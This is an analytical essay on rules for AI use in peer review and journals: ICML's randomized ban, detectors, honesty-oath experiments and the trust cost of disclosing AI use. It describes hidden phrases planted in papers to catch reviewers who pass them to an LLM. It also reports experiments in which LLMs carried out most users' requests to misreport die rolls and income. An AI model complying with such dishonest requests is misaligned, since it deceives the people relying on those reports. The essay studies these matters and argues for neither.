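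Reviews for papers under the permissive policy were about 7% longer than for papers moved to the ban, and area chairs rated them 0.08 points higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length halved this difference. When Kim and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, they found no difference in quality ratings. The ratings are a weak test of quality, because an area chair may be impressed by fluent prose without checking whether the criticisms are correct.

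Kim and colleagues argue that reviewers ignoring their policy can't alone explain the near-zero effects, since the ban did change how they wrote. This is true, but the ban changed only about 13 reviews in 100. If AI involvement raised a review's score by half a point, a lot on a six-point scale, the average difference between the groups would still be only about 0.06, which is within the margin of error. The experiment gives good evidence that this ban didn't affect which papers ICML accepted. It gives little evidence about whether AI affects reviewers' judgment, unless AI use differed between the groups by much more than the detector suggests.

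### Three counts of noncompliance

Before the conference, Agarwal and colleagues expected noncompliance to be "non-negligible, but not rampant". Whether this was accurate depends on which measure of noncompliance one trusts.

| Measure | What it counts | Under the ban | Under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous survey | Reviewers who said they used an LLM at all | 22.5% | 91.5% |
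| Pangram | Randomized reviewers' reviews not classed as human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% |
| Hidden-phrase check | Reviews containing phrases that only an LLM was told to include | 1.5% | 2.9% |

Only the Pangram row compares groups formed by lottery. In the other two rows, the reviewers under the permissive policy include everyone who had asked for it, so the differences between columns partly reflect reviewers' own choice of policy. The figures for the permissive policy also include a lot of AI use that the rules allowed.

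The hidden-phrase check gives the lowest count because the organizers designed it to avoid false accusations. They put the chance of wrongly flagging even one of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban at 1 in 10,000, and someone inspected every flagged review by hand. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the check may catch only the most careless violations.

The check's 1.5% is also a share of reviews, while the survey's 22.5% is a share of people, so their ratio of one to fifteen isn't the share of violators the conference caught. The flagged reviews came from 506 reviewers, between 4% and 5% of the roughly 11,000 under the ban. If the survey rate held for all the reviewers who weren't flagged, the conference caught about one violator in six. If half of the reviewers under the ban used AI, it caught about one in eleven.

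The gap between the survey and the detector is harder to explain. The survey's figure is less than half of the detector's, although I would expect it to be higher, because a reviewer who used AI on one review out of five counts as a violator in the survey. Suppose the survey was right and Pangram flagged every review by the 22.5% who admitted using an LLM. To reach 51.8%, it would still have had to flag 38% of the reviews by everyone else. In Saha and colleagues' test, Pangram flagged none of the human reviews from before chatbots. An error rate of 38% is hard to believe, even though researchers may write more like chatbots now and some flagged reviews may have passed through a grammar checker that the policy allowed.

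It is more likely that the survey missed many violators. It left out people the organizers had already caught, but including them would raise the rate only to about 26%. Unusually conscientious reviewers were overrepresented, since 41% of respondents had won the conference's top reviewing award, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Adjusting for this also barely changes the rate, to 23.3%. Another 124 respondents said they weren't sure which policy they had been under, and the published totals imply that at least 78 of them had used an LLM. Even if all the LLM users in this group had been under the ban, the rate would still be below a third.

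That leaves people who didn't answer the survey or answered it untruthfully. The survey went out in July, less than four months after the conference had punished hundreds of reviewers for the conduct it asked about, and some people may not have trusted its promise of anonymity. The real rate of noncompliance was probably well above 22.5%, though the detector can't give an exact figure. Even among reviewers who had asked for the ban, Pangram classed only 59% of reviews as human-written.

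### Why reviewers broke the rules or kept them

Many respondents also violated the permissive policy. Of the 425 under it, 36.5% reported at least one use that it explicitly prohibited. About 24% had used an LLM to brainstorm feedback or questions, 16% to draft an outline or part of the review, and 15% to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. These figures exclude uses that the policy didn't clearly address. For example, 41% had asked an LLM to check a paper's technical correctness, which is close to asking it for a judgment, and 23% had it expand their notes into full text.

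The survey can't establish that allowing people to use AI a little leads them to use it a lot, because the permissive group included the reviewers who were keenest on AI. Those reviewers might have broken a ban even more often.

Reviewers who thought some of their AI use had been, or might have been, inappropriate commonly blamed their workload, a lack of time and uncertainty about where the line was. People tend to choose flattering explanations for their own misconduct, and being overworked is more flattering than not caring. Uncertainty is a poor excuse for breaking the ban, which was about as clear as such a rule can be, but it is a plausible explanation for breaches of the permissive policy, which let reviewers ask an LLM to explain a paper but not to summarize it. Marie Soulière, head of editorial ethics at the publisher Frontiers, made a similar point in comments republished by Library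 Learning Space (2026), saying the case showed a research community "in need of clear guidance".

Among 609 reviewers who explained why they had not used an LLM, 61.7% cited the policy. Smaller groups wanted to protect their independent judgment (22.2%), distrusted LLMs' ability to review (21.5%) or said they didn't need one (12.2%), and many gave more than one reason. This is some of the best evidence that the rule itself influenced people, and it fits the difference between the randomized groups. It doesn't show why they obeyed, because reviewers who respected the conference's right to set rules and reviewers who feared for their own papers could both have cited the policy.

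The experiment also can't show how much reviewers would have used AI with no rule, because it compared a ban with partial permission. Reviewers who learn that polishing is allowed may start doing it, so the permission could have widened the gap as much as the ban did. Area chairs offer a rough comparison, since ICML gave them no specific guidance on LLMs, though their work is different. In the survey, 46.9% of them had used an LLM, about half the rate among reviewers under the permissive policy. Some area chairs who hadn't used one said they weren't sure whether AI was allowed, which suggests that cautious people may treat the lack of a rule as a ban.

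### The 497 rejected papers

On March 18, 2026, the organizers announced that they had rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the 398 reciprocal reviewers nominated for them had broken the ban. The other 108 people caught were not reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration, so this penalty did not apply to them. The conference deleted all 795 flagged reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers and all their reviews because the check had flagged more than half of each one's reviews.

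The penalty was severe, and it also affected coauthors, most of whom had presumably done nothing wrong. Area chairs had to look for replacement reviewers, and the organizers warned that some of the punished reviewers might stop responding about the papers they were still reviewing.

None of this can explain the difference between the randomized groups. Reviews were due on March 12, before anyone knew that ICML would carry out its threat. The experiment measures the effect of an announced ban backed by a threat of punishment. It can't isolate the effect of the threat, because reviewers in both groups faced it.

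According to Agarwal and colleagues, the hidden-phrase check was public knowledge for almost the whole reviewing period, yet it still caught 506 people. Some may have known about it but doubted that the conference would reject good papers over it. Since March 2026 that has been harder to doubt, so deterrence theory predicts better compliance at the next conference. A simple comparison with 2026 wouldn't prove that deterrence caused any improvement, because the models and reviewers' habits will also have changed.

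Reactions to the check were mixed. Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support", mostly because they were tired of careless AI-written reviews (*Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026). Shah led the effort, so he isn't a neutral judge of its popularity. When the NeurIPS conference adopted a similar check, the computer scientist Sören Auer objected that it treated reviewers as suspects. He had at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden instructions. If Tyler is right that people obey authorities they consider fair, this kind of resentment could undo some of the compliance that the check gains.

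### Whether such rules can be enforced

Most survey respondents thought that any policy on LLMs would be extremely difficult to enforce, but this rarely changed which policy they wanted. Of the 723 people who answered a question about this, only 29 said they would prefer a different policy if reviewers didn't fully comply. Some of those 29 wanted a complete ban, arguing that any permitted use will gradually expand and that a ban is at least clear, even if some people break it. Others wanted to permit AI broadly and judge only the quality of the reviews, arguing that restrictions nobody can enforce "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors".

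The evidence on detection supports the first group in one respect. A hidden phrase in a review proves a violation if LLMs are banned, but under the permissive policy reviewers were allowed to give the paper to a model, and ICML took no action over the reviews it flagged there. Agarwal and colleagues had admitted in December that parts of the permissive policy could not realistically be enforced. The second group is right that the burden falls on honest people. If most users found that AI saved them time, as 76% of users in the survey did, reviewers who obeyed the ban gave up that time, while most violators kept it and went unpunished.

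Kim and colleagues side partly with the second group. They suggest that without robust enforcement, conferences may do better to cultivate norms, offer guidance and align incentives than to impose strict restrictions. But their own experiment is evidence against giving up on restrictions so quickly. The ban reduced detectable AI text by a fifth even though reviewers had never seen the conference punish anyone for breaking it. No group in the experiment received norms and guidance alone, so nobody knows whether they would have achieved as much.

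Other conferences are trying different rules. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* permits limited AI help, but reviewers who use it to write or edit must also submit their original assessment in their own words and a record of what they asked the model. A final review that differs greatly from the original assessment counts as misrepresentation, and the penalties can include rejecting all the reviewer's papers. The required documents give organizers something to check besides a detector's score, and AI help becomes less attractive because reviewers have to write the assessment anyway. However, reviewers can still falsely claim that they didn't use AI.

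NeurIPS is running another randomized experiment in 2026. For each paper, it assigns consenting reviewers to work unaided, with an LLM and minimal guidance, or with an LLM and more structured guidance. The LLM runs inside the conference's reviewing system, which logs every exchange. The logs will show how people used the official tool, but not whether someone in the unaided group opened a different chatbot.

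## Experiments on honesty pledges and on admitting AI use

The ICML experiment couldn't separate conscience from fear of punishment. Psychologists and economists have studied conscience alone, using games in which players can lie for money without being punished. In some of these games, players first promise to be honest. Other experiments measure how much trust people lose by admitting that they used AI. These two kinds of experiment bear on the informal terms in the disclosure condition, which are the value *h* that people put on honesty and the loss *c* from admitting AI use.

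### Signing at the top of the form

In 2012, Lisa Shu and four colleagues reported that people were more honest when they signed a form at the top instead of the bottom. In their first experiment, 101 students had five minutes to solve 20 math puzzles, then reported their own scores on a mock tax form and earned $1 for each puzzle they said they had solved. Of those who signed a declaration at the bottom of the form, 79% overstated their scores, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. The paper also described a field experiment with 13,488 customers of a US car insurer. Drivers have a reason to understate their mileage, and those who signed at the top reported driving 10% more than those who signed at the bottom.

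Governments around the world tried to apply the idea. But Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran six new experiments with 5,794 people and found no effect of signing first. All five original authors had joined the team by the last experiment, which repeated the puzzle experiment with 1,235 people. Reported scores differed by 0.04 standard deviations between people who signed at the beginning and those who signed at the end, compared with 1.05 in the original.

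The team also posted the original data, and other researchers found signs of fraud in them. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, showed in 2021 that the insurance customers' mileages were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000, with nobody above that, whereas real drivers cluster around typical distances. None of the thousands of customers seemed to have rounded a handwritten odometer reading either, which suggests that the numbers came from a random number generator. In *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2023) used traces in a spreadsheet to show that someone had moved rows between conditions in the puzzle experiment. They believe that a different person tampered with each study. The journal has retracted the team's paper.

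A conference or court should therefore expect no effect from moving its AI declaration from the end of a form to the beginning. These experiments don't establish whether a declaration helps at all, because nearly everyone in them signed one at some point. Kristal and colleagues stress that they didn't set out to test honesty statements in general.

Small experiments suggest that promising to be honest reduces cheating and lying, but the evidence is fragile. In *Collective Honesty?*, 9 of 23 people overstated their scores without signing a pledge, compared with 2 of 20 who signed at the top. One more cheat among those who signed would have raised the *p*-value from 0.04 to about 0.10. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, a truth-telling oath lowered the share of dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, though chance could fairly easily produce that difference too. The oath mainly reduced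 lies that hurt the other player and had less effect on lies that benefited both players.

Larger bodies of evidence suggest a smaller effect. An earlier meta-analysis of 124 results put the average effect of oaths, pledges and honor codes at 0.27 standard deviations, but corrections for unpublished failures lowered this to as little as 0.14. The average effect across the seven studies in *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* was 0.13, and in one of them the oath made people less honest.

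### Twenty-one oaths

*I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), the largest test, compared 21 oaths in a single game with 21,506 people in the UK and the US. Players earned money by sorting numbers quickly and then declared their income. They paid 35% of the declared amount to the Red Cross as a "tax", so anyone who declared less kept more. The researchers knew what each player had earned but punished nobody. In Becker's terms *pF* was zero, yet 69% of players who took no oath declared everything.

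Two authors of the retracted paper were among the more than 40 collaborators, though Zickfeld handled the data and made them public.

One group took no oath, and another promised only to "provide honest information in this study". Most of the other oaths added a sentence to that promise.

| Oath | Average share of income declared | Players who underreported | Reliably better than no oath? |
|---|---|---|---|
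| None | 82.3% | 31.3% | |
| Bare promise | 85.0% | 27.5% | No |
| Promise about reporting income from this task | 89.7% | 18.5% | Yes |
| "Misreporting is forbidden" | 89.4% | 21.5% | Yes |
| Dishonesty takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 22.2% | Yes |
| Most people agree that honesty is right | 87.0% | 24.3% | Yes |
| 89% of earlier players were honest | 86.7% | 23.4% | Yes |
| "I am an honest person" | 84.7% | 27.8% | No |
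| Swearing "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% | No |
| Earning fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% | No |

On average, an oath raised the declared share of income by 3.9 percentage points. The share of players who cheated fell from 31.3% to about 25%, so roughly four in five would-be cheaters still cheated. ICML's ban on detectable AI text had a similar proportional effect, though the two settings have little else in common.

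Ten of the 21 oaths worked better than having no oath, after a correction for the number of comparisons. The best one named the specific act and nearly halved the lost tax, from 21.9% to 11.6%. The best result among many is probably partly luck, and adjusting for this lowers that oath's advantage from 8.5 to 7.4 points. No oath reliably did better than the bare promise, so the ranking of wordings is less certain than the finding that oaths help a little.

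Still, the most effective oaths made clear what counted as dishonest, while appeals to honor, character and trust did little. If this carries over to AI, a lawyer who has to declare "I have opened every case cited here" should be more careful than one who promises to use AI responsibly. The second most effective oath also reads more like notice of a rule than a promise. Zickfeld and colleagues didn't test the same sentences without the commitment, so a plain reminder might have worked just as well.

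Two of the oaths come close to Bicchieri's conditions for a norm. One told players what most people approve of, and the other told them what most people had done. Each raised compliance by less than 5 points over no oath and by about 2 points over the bare promise, which could be due to chance. Being told by a stranger what other strangers think and do may influence people less than knowing their own colleagues.

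Committees that draft such statements shouldn't rely on their own judgment about wording. The project's experts predicted how well each oath would do, and their predictions had almost no correlation with the results (0.07). Having players retype an oath instead of ticking a box made little difference overall, but for the best oath the gain was 12.6 points among those who retyped it and 5.0 among those who ticked the box.

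The tax at stake averaged about 24 pence per player, and nobody in the game had a deadline. Someone who gives up 24 pence to avoid feeling bad about lying might still lie to save a weekend's work. The oath's effect may also fade with time. Players who took it just before declaring their income declared 87.4% of it, against 85.0% for those who took it before the sorting task, which lasted two minutes at most. The gap is small, but a pledge that students sign in September still has to affect their behavior during exams in May.

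Field studies have given less encouraging results. Zickfeld and colleagues describe the findings on oaths against tax evasion, exam cheating and insurance fraud as mixed or null. Aarhus University's *A promise is not just a promise* suggests that oaths might help employers with problems such as lying in job interviews, but adds that researchers have not yet shown this.

### Cheating through a machine

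A pledge appeals to people's wish to think of themselves as honest, which may be easier to do when a machine does the lying. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In most of them, players watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each number, earning 1 cent for a one and up to 6 cents for a six.

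The first experiment assigned 597 Americans at random to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways:

- Of those who reported for themselves, 95% were honest.
- When players had to tell the program exactly what to report for each roll, about 75% gave honest instructions.
- When they chose example data for the program to learn from, about 50% chose the honest set.
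- When they only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy.

The rates were almost the same in a second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues think a vague instruction spares people the discomfort of spelling out a lie. They hadn't expected exact instructions to reduce honesty too, since someone who types "if I roll a two, report a six" can hardly claim not to know what will happen.

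The 15% figure probably exaggerates the change. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the end counted as honest. A player who carelessly picked a setting at random would land on the honest one about 14% of the time. A middle setting may also have looked like a sensible compromise to people who didn't think of it as lying. The main results held when the researchers measured how much the reports overstated the rolls, but careless choices would inflate that measure as well.

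In later experiments, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary English for both a human agent and an LLM. About a quarter asked for some cheating, at similar rates for human agents and LLMs. In a version of the tax game, participants wanted LLMs to declare 82.9% of income and human agents to declare 85.0%, a real but small difference.

Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for complete dishonesty, even though refusing cost them money, while the LLMs carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die game. Köbis and colleagues tried adding warnings to the instructions, and the most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message. General reminders about fairness had much less effect on most models. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have replaced, so current models could refuse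 at quite different rates.

None of these games forbade AI use, so they measure lying with AI's help rather than secret AI use. They are mainly relevant to partial permissions like ICML's. Under such a rule, a reviewer whose chatbot adds new criticisms to a draft can tell themselves that they only asked for polishing. Delegating to AI also removes a check that informal norms have always depended on. A junior colleague may refuse a manager's request for a misleading summary, or at least question it, whereas a compliant chatbot will write it without objecting.

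### The cost of owning up

Even people who value honesty may keep quiet about using AI if admitting it would hurt them. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) is the main attempt to measure that harm. It reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, covering tasks from job applications to graphic design, in which those who disclosed AI use consistently lost trust. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives three examples. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that AI had helped with grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

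Trust fell further when somebody else revealed the AI use than when the user admitted it. In an article on a University of Arizona site, Schilke and Reimann describe a difficult choice between admitting AI use and facing a backlash now, or hiding it and risking exposure later.

For most people, deciding whether to admit AI use may not be that difficult. Suppose, as an invented example, that admitting it lowers trust by 16 points and being exposed lowers it by 32. Someone who cares only about trust would do better to admit it if the chance of exposure is above 50%. ICML probably caught between one in six and one in eleven of the people who broke its ban. At those odds, exposure would have to lower trust at least six times as much as admission does before reputation alone favored honesty.

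The penalty seems to be for using AI in particular, not just for having had help. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) compared employees who used AI with employees who relied on help from other people. Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox (2026) report in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* that observers thought the AI users were less competent, less motivated and less worth hiring.

*When disclosure rules are not enough* (Mirończuk, 2026) describes a similar comparison for science, which Niszczota and Conway made in 2023. They asked 402 Americans about a researcher who delegated part of a project either to a language model or to a PhD student. People who read about the model found the delegation less moral, expected less accurate work and were less willing to trust the researcher with future projects. The participants were laypeople, and scientists might be more forgiving, or might know more about what can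 go wrong.

In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, even people who often used AI themselves had less trust in those who admitted using it. Raters with a favorable view of technology also trusted them less, but the penalty was smaller. Employees might therefore be reluctant to be the first to admit using chatbots, even in a workplace where most people use them.

The experiments don't show what will happen as AI use becomes normal. They compare people who disclose AI use with people who say nothing and benefit from the assumption that they did the work alone. Once readers assume that everybody uses AI, people who say nothing will no longer get that credit, and the gap could close even if attitudes toward AI don't improve. Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether the penalty will fade.

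The percentages may also not apply to people who already know each other. Raters in experiments of this kind usually judge a stranger from very little information, so a single unflattering fact strongly affects their judgment. An editor who has worked with a reporter for ten years knows much more about that reporter. A one-off rating also can't show how colleagues respond to the fifth or fiftieth disclosure, when they have seen whether the work is reliable.

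### Whether it helps to explain the checking

Disclosures of AI use usually leave out how the person checked the output. Mirończuk suggests that this omission may cause some of the distrust, because readers form a bad opinion before they can learn whether the author was careful. Niszczota and Conway's participants, for instance, knew which task the researcher had delegated to AI but nothing about any checks. If Mirończuk is right, describing the checks should reduce the distrust.

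The little evidence from news readers points the other way. *Designed by Journalists, but Is It for Readers?* (Prajod, 2026) discusses an experiment in which 34 people read news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line label or a detailed statement. The detailed statement covered human oversight, who was responsible for the article and how to report errors, which is roughly what journalists' guidelines recommend. Readers trusted articles with detailed statements less than those with one-line labels, which didn't lower trust compared with no disclosure.

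With only 34 readers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate loss of trust from the short label. The detailed statement also combined several pieces of information, so it is unclear which of them lowered trust. In interviews, readers said they valued some of these on their own, such as knowing that a person had been involved. Perhaps the statement lowered trust because of its length, since a paragraph about safeguards makes AI's role look larger than a single line does.

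Readers also checked an article's sources more often when it carried either kind of disclosure, and most often when the disclosure was detailed. Checking is sensible when a text might contain machine errors, but an outlet that wants to keep its readers' trust has an incentive to choose the least informative label. Prajod warns that one-line labels have a drawback too, because readers who know that AI was involved, but not how, spend effort searching the text for signs of it.

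The readers still wanted transparency, and 24 of the 34 thought governments should regulate AI disclosure in news. Their ideal formats included an information button that opens the details, a bar showing AI's share of the work, a general statement about the outlet's practices, and a "no AI used" label. Several of these would let readers decide when to look. However, preferences stated in interviews are weak evidence of how people would react to actual disclosures, and an outlet that used AI could still print the "no AI used" label.

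### Forms that help authors disclose

Some people fail to disclose AI use without meaning to hide it. They may not know what a journal requires, or may have forgotten what they did. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people generated ideas and wrote, partly with AI. A week later, participants often misremembered which ideas and sentences had been their own, particularly when they had combined their own work with the AI's. The disclosure condition doesn't account for this, because it assumes that users know what they have to disclose.

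Ahmetoglu and colleagues designed a form, DAISY, that asks authors about each stage of their research and writing and then generates an AI disclosure statement. They based it on publishers' policies, 100 recent papers and sessions with 11 academics. In a test, 31 authors each wrote one statement unaided and produced another with the form. The DAISY statements were 127 characters longer on average, about one extra sentence, and met more of the researchers' criteria for completeness. Authors preferred being able to edit the generated text.

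The researchers had worried that a more explicit statement would make authors uneasy, but the authors were no less comfortable with it, though they didn't have to face any readers. If referees react as the news readers did, a fuller statement could reduce trust in an author more than a vague one would, a possibility Prajod raises for research papers. The form makes disclosure easier and more accurate without lowering *c*. All 31 authors wrote a statement because the researchers asked them to, so the test doesn't show whether a form like this would persuade any of the much larger number who currently declare nothing.

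## Journals: what authors and reviewers disclose and what detectors find

Academic publishers settled on two rules in 2023. Only people can be authors, because software can't take responsibility for a paper, and authors who use AI have to disclose it. ICMJE and the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals on misconduct, both issued guidelines with these rules, and large publishers such as Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley updated their policies. *Science* at first banned AI-generated text, but now allows it if authors cite it properly, as Purdy notes in *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*.

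Journals still agree on these principles. Of the 100 journals covered by *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals*, 97 bar AI authors and 96 require disclosure. They agree much less on how to disclose. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* looked at 29 journals that have AI policies and that orthopedic surgeons might publish in. Eleven wanted the disclosure in the methods section and four in its own section. Others wanted it in the cover letter or in several places, or didn't specify. The *American Journal of Political Science* asks for much more detail than most. Reiter and Berinsky tell authors to name each tool, its provider and its version, and warn that "ChatGPT" isn't specific enough. An author who sends a rejected paper to another journal may therefore have to write a new declaration.

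### Five million papers

He and Bu tried to measure whether such policies had changed what authors do. In January 2025 they collected the policies of 5,114 journals, all in the top quarter of their fields in a standard citation ranking. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI, two allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy that He and Bu could identify. Because so few journals banned AI or allowed it without disclosure, they grouped all the journals with a policy and compared them with the rest. They used the frequencies of adjectives in 5.2 million abstracts to estimate how much AI text each group had published between January 2021 and June 2025.

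The estimated share of AI text rose quickly from 2023, at nearly the same rate in the two groups. The difference in growth rates wasn't significant overall (*p* = 0.72), within any broad field, or among either English-speaking or non-English-speaking countries. AI text grew fastest in the physical sciences, in open-access journals and among authors in non-English-speaking countries, especially China.

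Of the 75,172 papers whose full text He and Bu searched, only 76 disclosed AI help with writing. The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later, when the estimated share of AI text was still about 40 times higher. The latest rate is based on at most about 19 disclosures, because the sample included only 4,513 papers from 2025.

The count may also miss disclosures in a separate section just before the references, the second most common place journals ask for them.

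### Whether the policies failed

The statistical test behind He and Bu's finding of no difference was fairly weak, even though the study covered 5.2 million papers. The test compared monthly growth rates, and the published statistics imply only about 30 of these for each group. On a logarithmic scale, the AI share grew by an average of 0.042 a month in journals with a policy and 0.059 in journals without one. If the logarithms are natural, that compounds over 29 months to 3.4-fold growth with a policy and 5.5-fold without. These averages depend only on the first and last months, so they are poor evidence that policies slowed AI use, but the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

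He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy. A journal that introduced one in December 2024 counts as having had it all along, so two years of papers written without a policy dilute whatever effect it had. Papers also take months to get through review, which delays any effect further. Between January and October 2025, nearly 800 more journals began to require disclosure, and He and Bu had counted most of them as having no policy.

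Authors may also draft a paper before choosing a journal, and a journal with no policy on its own site may belong to a publisher that has one. If the 2023 rules changed habits across whole fields, authors would behave similarly at journals with and without a policy, so comparing the two groups would not detect the change.

Most of the policies weren't meant to reduce AI writing. Among journals that require disclosure, 96.8% allow authors to use AI for writing and editing. Every author could have a chatbot polish the paper and still comply by disclosing it. The estimates of AI text include this permitted polishing, so an increase is weak evidence of how many authors broke a rule.

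Y. Wang objected to the study in *Policy snapshots cannot establish journal AI-policy failure*, a letter to *PNAS*, which had published the study. *Reply to Wang* (He and Bu, 2026) answers that most of Wang's points, including the missing dates and the publication delays, had already been acknowledged. It says the study asked whether the current policies as a whole had produced restraint or public transparency, and was never meant to estimate the causal effect of each journal's policy. The study concluded that the policies had produced neither restraint nor transparency.

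This is a large concession, because AI use might have risen even faster without the policies, so the rise alone can't show that they failed. The original title, which says that the policies "fail to curb the surge", encourages readers to draw the causal conclusion that He and Bu now disclaim. He and Bu have a better answer to Wang's point that their search misses declarations in cover letters and submission forms. They reply that these declarations do nothing for public transparency.

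He and Bu suggest that the policies may have encouraged some authors to disclose, but their data give this little support. Two-thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in journals with a policy, but about 70% of all the journals had one. Unless the journals with a policy published an unusually small share of the papers in the sample, their authors were no more likely to disclose than authors in the other journals. A general change in authors' habits could explain the rising rate just as well.

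### Asking every author

Journals usually put their disclosure rule in the instructions to authors, which are easy to skim, but some medical publishers require every author to say whether they used AI. BMJ Group made disclosure compulsory in April 2024. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues counted the disclosures at 49 of its journals up to November in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*. Authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 of 25,114 submissions (5.7%), and 87% of those who disclosed it had used it to improve their writing.

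Since 2023, the JAMA Network has asked authors whether they used AI. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) reports that authors declared using AI in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts. The rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025.

These rates are roughly 30 to 60 times the 0.1% that He and Bu found in published papers. Much of the gap seems to come from comparing submissions with published papers, so it is weak evidence that a compulsory question works far better than an instruction. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) searched the acknowledgments of 7,251 articles that *JAMA Network Open* published between January 2022 and March 2025, and found that only 15 (0.2%) disclosed using an LLM to write. Yet authors had declared AI use in 4.1% of manuscripts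 submitted to the same journal.

Part of this twentyfold difference arises because the two teams counted different things. Wolfrath and colleagues included articles from before ChatGPT and excluded uses such as coding. If all 15 disclosures came from the later half of the articles, and 58% of the declarations at submission were about editing or drafting, as they were across the JAMA Network, the rates would be about 0.4% in print and 2.4% at submission, still a sixfold difference. The journal may have rejected a larger share of manuscripts with declared AI use, or may not have printed every declaration.

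So a journal that asks every author about AI use may still publish almost as few disclosures as the journals in He and Bu's sample. A publisher could test whether asking directly helps by doing so with a random half of its authors and giving the others only the written instructions, but none of these studies did that.

Most AI use still goes undisclosed when journals require authors to answer a question about it. Evanko and Di Natale, in *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, ran an AI detector on texts submitted to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). It flagged 23% of abstracts in 2024, compared with 0.2% before ChatGPT. If authors at BMJ journals used AI as often as these cancer researchers, about one in four of those who did disclosed it. That is much higher than He and Bu's one in 40, but the estimate combines data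 from different journals, and BMJ's count also includes uses other than writing.

The true proportion of AI-using authors who disclose it could be lower, because detectors miss some AI use. At *JAMA Network Open*, Wolfrath and colleagues' detector flagged 11.3% of the articles published in March 2025, but it flagged only six of the 15 articles whose authors had disclosed using an LLM to write, perhaps because the others contained too little AI text. It presumably also missed many articles whose authors used AI lightly and didn't disclose it.

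In The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, Avi Staiman lists the reasons for not disclosing AI use that he has heard while training more than 30,000 researchers. The main reason is that authors fear an editor or reviewer will hold it against them, which fits the experiments showing that people are trusted less when they admit using AI. Some authors don't know what they have to report. One researcher told Staiman that he doesn't report AI use for tasks he could have done himself. Others confuse AI writing with plagiarism and try to make it undetectable, and some know that publishers rarely check.

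Staiman's evidence is informal, and he owns an editing company that serves these authors. He says the company has received a surge of requests to remove signs of AI from texts. If that is typical, some authors are putting effort into hiding their AI use rather than disclosing it as journals hoped they would.

Editors could reduce the fear by telling reviewers how to treat a disclosure. *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, an analysis of policies from ten publishers and conferences, finds a lack of such guidance and proposes minimum conditions for interpreting disclosures fairly.

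### A ban on AI in cancer journals' reviews

In late 2023, the AACR journals banned reviewers from using generative AI. The number of reviews the detector flagged had been rising since the start of that year. It fell in the last quarter, after the ban, and then rose steadily again.

Evanko and Di Natale write that detections fell by more than 50%, but the figures they give are 46 and 34, a drop of 26%. One of these figures must be wrong, and nothing else in their published summary shows which.

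The difference matters because the counts are small. If reviewers had ignored the ban completely, the count would still fall by chance from 46 to 34 or lower about one time in nine, but to 22 only a few times in a thousand.

Either way, the fall didn't last. The detector flagged 348 reviews in 2024, an average of 87 per quarter. That is nearly twice the number just before the ban, if Evanko and Di Natale used the same cutoff throughout. But AI use was rising almost everywhere, and the AACR data have no comparison group, so they can't rule out that it would have risen faster without the ban. ICML's randomized ban, which reduced detectable AI text by about a fifth, is better evidence that such rules have some effect.

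The detector flagged 4.8% of AACR reviews in 2024, compared with 23% of abstracts. The ban may have contributed to this gap, but authors also have more reason to polish their abstracts than reviewers have to polish reports that few people will read.

Declarations by reviewers are even harder to interpret. The highest rate in the JAMA Network was at *JAMA Network Open*, where only 0.9% of reviewers declared AI use. Perlis and colleagues suggest that the rate may be low because the network's guidance forbids such use. Some reviewers may have followed the guidance, and others may have used AI without declaring it because that would have meant admitting a violation.

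### From disclosure to rejection

Some conferences and archives now punish authors as well as asking them to disclose AI use. For its 2026 conference, ICLR required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of an LLM and held them responsible for its output. An analysis of the submissions then found more than 50% AI text in 9% of the papers, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025).

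In response, ICLR announced that it would desk-reject (reject without completing peer review) papers with extensive undisclosed AI use. The organizers used detectors only to choose papers for closer inspection. They promised to act only if an area chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references.

This protects honest authors but probably lets many others through. ICLR (2026) reports that it desk-rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for violations of all kinds. If 9% of submissions had more than 50% AI text, that would be about 1,760 papers, so most of them can't have been desk-rejected. Some of their authors presumably disclosed their AI use and broke no rule.

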